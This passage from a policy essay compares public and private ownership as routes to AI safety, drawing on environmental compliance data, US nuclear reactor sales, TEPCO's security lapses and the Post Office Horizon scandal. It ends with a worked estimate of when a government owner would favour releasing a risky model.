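For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. They controlled for differences such as facility size, past violations, state, and county poverty and unemployment.

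| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a high-priority clean air violator | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report on it properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
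| A fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Most of the differences in violations were small in absolute terms. A public plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break clean air rules in a given year, and a public water utility had roughly one extra health violation every fifty years.

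The failures to test and report matter most for AI because they reflect on management more directly. A missed water sample is nearly always management's fault, while a health violation can result from a polluted river that no manager controls. The safety staff in the test case also want managers to finish testing before acting.

The results have limits. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities no longer did significantly worse. Wallsten and Kosec's earlier analysis of drinking water violations concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures contain several differences. Public operators may also take on harder jobs that companies avoid. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*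 (2015). Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which have much less money and expertise than a national government running an AI laboratory would.

### Why public operators may be harder to regulate

Konisky and Teodoro argue that obeying the law is politically harder for public utilities. A private utility that needs better filters can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility first has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills.

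Public managers often have less to lose than private ones when they break the law. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the same residents the law is meant to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply. Regulators may also see public managers as colleagues, and public agencies win more often than private companies when they appeal to courts or legislators. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam.

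A state-owned AI developer could have even more powerful political allies, particularly if the armed forces wanted its models. If a regulator blocked a release, the developer could ask the president to pressure the regulator or ask Congress for an exemption. Konisky and Teodoro cite Wilson and Rachal, who concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Wilson and Rachal suggested that people who want more regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands.

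The gap in fines supports the worry that a state with a stake in AI developers would regulate them gently, though the leniency did not come from regulators wanting a share of the profits. In Konisky and Teodoro's account, regulators go easy on public agencies because punishing them is politically damaging and often ineffective. A developer in which the state held a non-voting 5% would still be a private company that a regulator could fine or shut down, so lenient regulation should be a much worse problem under full ownership.

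### Reactors under new owners

Even if public operators break more rules, private ones might take more dangerous risks to earn a profit. The economist Catherine Hausman tested this by studying sales of American nuclear reactors around 2000. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, whereas the new owners sold power at market prices.

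Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. For example, if yearly incidents fell from ten to six in the first group and from ten to eight in the second, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer incidents a year, and the rest of the first group's drop would reflect improvements across the industry.

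Hausman tracked fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All four measures improved at the reactors that utilities had sold. Those reactors also ran more of the time, which one might expect to cause more accidents. In an article for the London School of Economics, she describes the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are rare, but says the results held up when she analysed the data in several ways.

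Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of research on initiating events, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman responded in a published comment (2019). A cautious reading is that the sales did not visibly make reactors less safe, but the evidence that they improved safety is fragile.

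*Electricity Market Deregulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned companies, although they are often called public utilities. The sales therefore don't allow a comparison of public and private ownership. Hausman's study instead tests whether stronger profit incentives make a dangerous business more reckless, and in this industry they apparently did not.

Hausman thinks the reason is that an idle reactor loses its owner a lot of money. According to a summary of related research in NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, the sales moved the cost of poor operation from customers to shareholders.

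An invented example shows why this depends on the regulator. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day. Skipping some maintenance would save $4 million a year but add a 10% chance of a malfunction. If the regulator keeps the reactor closed for 60 days after a malfunction, the expected loss is $6 million, so a profit-seeking owner does the maintenance. If the owner can restart after ten days, the expected loss is $1 million, so the owner skips it. An owner who could charge customers for the lost power would have little financial reason to do the maintenance in either case.

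Hausman accepts that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator. She also notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that limited liability gives private owners too little reason to prevent one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, having few future profits to protect.

American nuclear companies also supervise one another. Public anger over an accident at one plant can hurt every operator, so they have a shared interest in catching a careless one. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which calls it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. Its inspections also affect what plants pay for insurance. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the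 federal regulator.

That resembles the "Race to the Top" that Amodei hopes for among AI developers. But the institute could turn to an agency with the power to close a plant, whereas an AI company that learned of a rival's carelessness could tell the press or CAISI, neither of which could stop the rival's next training run.

### TEPCO and its regulator

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is a better test of state control than the American sales. It was investor-owned when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The Japanese government rescued it in 2012, and a state fund has held a majority of its votes since then. The fund and TEPCO write a business plan together and submit it to the government for approval, while TEPCO's managers run the plants.

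The state controlled TEPCO's strategy but also needed its profits to help pay for the disaster. Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's largest nuclear plant, would bring in much of that money.

Intruder detection equipment at the plant was faulty from March 2020. That September, an employee used a colleague's ID card to get past a guard and into the central control room. On 27 January 2021, TEPCO told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that a contractor had damaged some of the detection equipment. In February it said it had repaired part of the damage but found other faults, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*.

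The final count was 15 faulty locations. The regulator judged the backup measures inadequate at ten of them, The Japan Times (2021) reported. TEPCO had left those ten unattended for more than a month. World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart* reports that the regulator gave the failures its worst rating and concluded that the plant's management had declined so far that it had not properly checked its own security measures for a long time.

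In April 2021, the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which postponed the restart. The commissioners had considered revoking the company's licence, Nuclear Engineering International reported. They lifted the ban in December 2023, after more than two and a half years of inspections. On the regulator's instruction, TEPCO also set up an independent committee to review its security, according to the company's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021).

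After nine years of state control, TEPCO was therefore still failing to check its own security, even at the plant on which its recovery depended. The state cannot fairly be blamed for creating the problem, since TEPCO had admitted to falsifying safety records in 2002, when it was still privately owned. But majority state control did not fix it, and further lapses followed. In November 2025, the regulator disclosed that an employee had mishandled confidential security documents, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's watchdog flags document mishandling at TEPCO nuclear plant* (2025).

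The ban is also evidence that regulators don't always go easy on public operators. The Nuclear Regulation Authority cost a state-controlled company years of income that the state badly wanted. Japan had created the authority in 2012, partly because the previous regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new regulator had the right to inspect the plant and the power to stop it, so it did well on the last section's tests of access and consequence.

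The Nuclear Regulation Authority did less well on reporting, for understandable reasons. In *Security Incidents at TEPCO Kashiwazaki-Kariwa NPS* (2021), a set of slides for its outside advisers, it admitted that it had withheld most of the information about the case and asked how to balance transparency with security. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty whenever a report on a weak safeguard might show attackers how to get past it.

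The regulator learned of the damaged equipment from TEPCO, about ten months after the plant became vulnerable. Even a regulator with strong powers can discover a problem late if the operator does not know its own weaknesses.

### The Post Office and its owner

The British government owns all of the Post Office, but for years it knew little about the company's wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract. Sub-postmasters had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999, Horizon, an unreliable computer system from the technology company Fujitsu, reported shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

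The government had decided in advance to stay out of such matters. In July 1999 a minister told Parliament that the Post Office's board and management were responsible for its arrangements with sub-postmasters, according to the business department's submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). He said the government would limit itself to general policy and overall financial control, and that with some 18,000 branches it would be impractical for ministers to take part in individual disputes.

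Leaving disputes over a village shop's accounts to management rather than ministers was sensible as a general rule, and close to what the OECD recommends for state-owned companies. But hundreds of similar disputes about one computer system were evidence that the system might be faulty, and a government that left each one to management had no good way of noticing the pattern.

When complaints did reach the government, it passed responsibility back to the company. UK Government Investments (UKGI), which manages the state's shares in companies, explains in its *UKGI Response to pre-Statutory Inquiry Batch Request 004* that officials and ministers regarded the complaints as "an operational matter" for the Post Office, because Horizon was its accounting system. The people whom sub-postmasters accused of ignoring the system's faults therefore had to investigate those accusations themselves.

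Pat McFadden, a former postal affairs minister, told the inquiry that his handover note had not mentioned the complaints. He first heard of the prosecutions when a journalist from Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, asked him for comment, The Independent reported. Another former minister, Margot James, testified that officials had told her the complaints were for the courts to resolve. She regretted not challenging the Post Office's board harder in private and said neither the company nor UKGI had given her enough information, according to AOL. UKGI's own description of its role makes these accounts plausible, although former ministers have an obvious reason to say that nobody told them.

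A government seat on the board did not solve the problem. The government appointed its first representative in April 2012, according to UK Government Investments (2022), after most of the prosecutions had taken place. But its representatives then served for years while the Post Office continued to defend Horizon. Tom Cooper, who held the seat from 2018 to 2023, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that he had previously run mergers and acquisitions work at two large banks. That experience would have been more useful for overseeing finances than for questioning a computer system.

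More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, about twenty years after it introduced the Horizon accounting system, the Post Office settled with them, and a court ruled that the system had been unreliable. Journalists, the victims and a judge had done more to expose the problem than the government, which owned the Post Office.

The same scandal might have happened under private ownership. English law also lets private companies bring prosecutions, and Fujitsu, a private company, knew more about Horizon than any minister did. The case shows only that a state can own all of a company, place someone on its board and have every legal power it needs to ask questions, yet still fail to learn about serious harm.

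In the test case, a minister who owned the developer could make the same mistake by treating a dispute about cyber tests as a technical matter for management. An ownership policy could prevent this by listing what managers must always report, such as an inconclusive test or a written objection from safety staff. It could also let staff take objections directly to someone outside the company. The minister could then leave most decisions to managers without depending on them to report problems.

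### How far the lessons apply to AI

The law specifies which contaminants a water utility must test for, how it must test and how much of each is allowed. Konisky and Teodoro could count violations only because those rules existed. AI developers have no such standards, so their managers have much more room to decide what counts as safe.

Supporters of public ownership can therefore fairly argue that an owner's power to decide whatever the rules leave open matters more in AI than in water. But the state had that power at TEPCO and the Post Office and either did not use it or used it too late. A minister would find an AI model even harder to question than the Post Office's accounting system.

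The difference between regulators matters more. Government agencies could keep Hausman's reactors and TEPCO's plants closed for as long as they thought necessary. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause its training. The American evidence therefore gives little reason to think that, under today's federal law, private AI developers would be as careful as private reactor owners. If Congress gave a regulator the power to keep a model offline after an incident, developers would have a financial reason to prevent incidents, as reactor owners do.

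The best safety argument for public ownership may be that it could end a race between developers, but none of these cases tests it. A city's water utility, for example, does not race competitors to release new products. A single public AI laboratory might be slower to fix its faults, as TEPCO was, and still be safer than two private laboratories that each feared losing customers to the other.

The cases also provide little evidence about global accidents. Nuclear disasters have happened under both forms of ownership, since the Soviet state ran Chernobyl and private shareholders owned TEPCO at the time of Fukushima. But most of the harm from a reactor accident usually falls on the country that owns or regulates the plant, so its government has good reason to prevent one. An AI-assisted cyberattack, however, could do most of its damage abroad.

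Suppose the US government owned all of the developer in the second section's worked example but counted only what happened to Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's people. If the damage and the benefits to users were spread evenly across the world, Americans would gain about $21 billion from early release, nearly all of it the company's extra earnings. Their expected share of the $200 billion loss would be $8.4 billion. Adding the $10 billion that the company might expect to lose would bring the total to $18.4 billion, so the government would still favour release.

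The American government would instead wait if the damage fell mainly on rich countries. If Americans bore a quarter of the damage and received a quarter of the users' benefits, roughly their share of the world economy, they would gain $27.5 billion and face an expected loss of $50 billion. Even then, their government would accept about twice as much risk as the world's public would.
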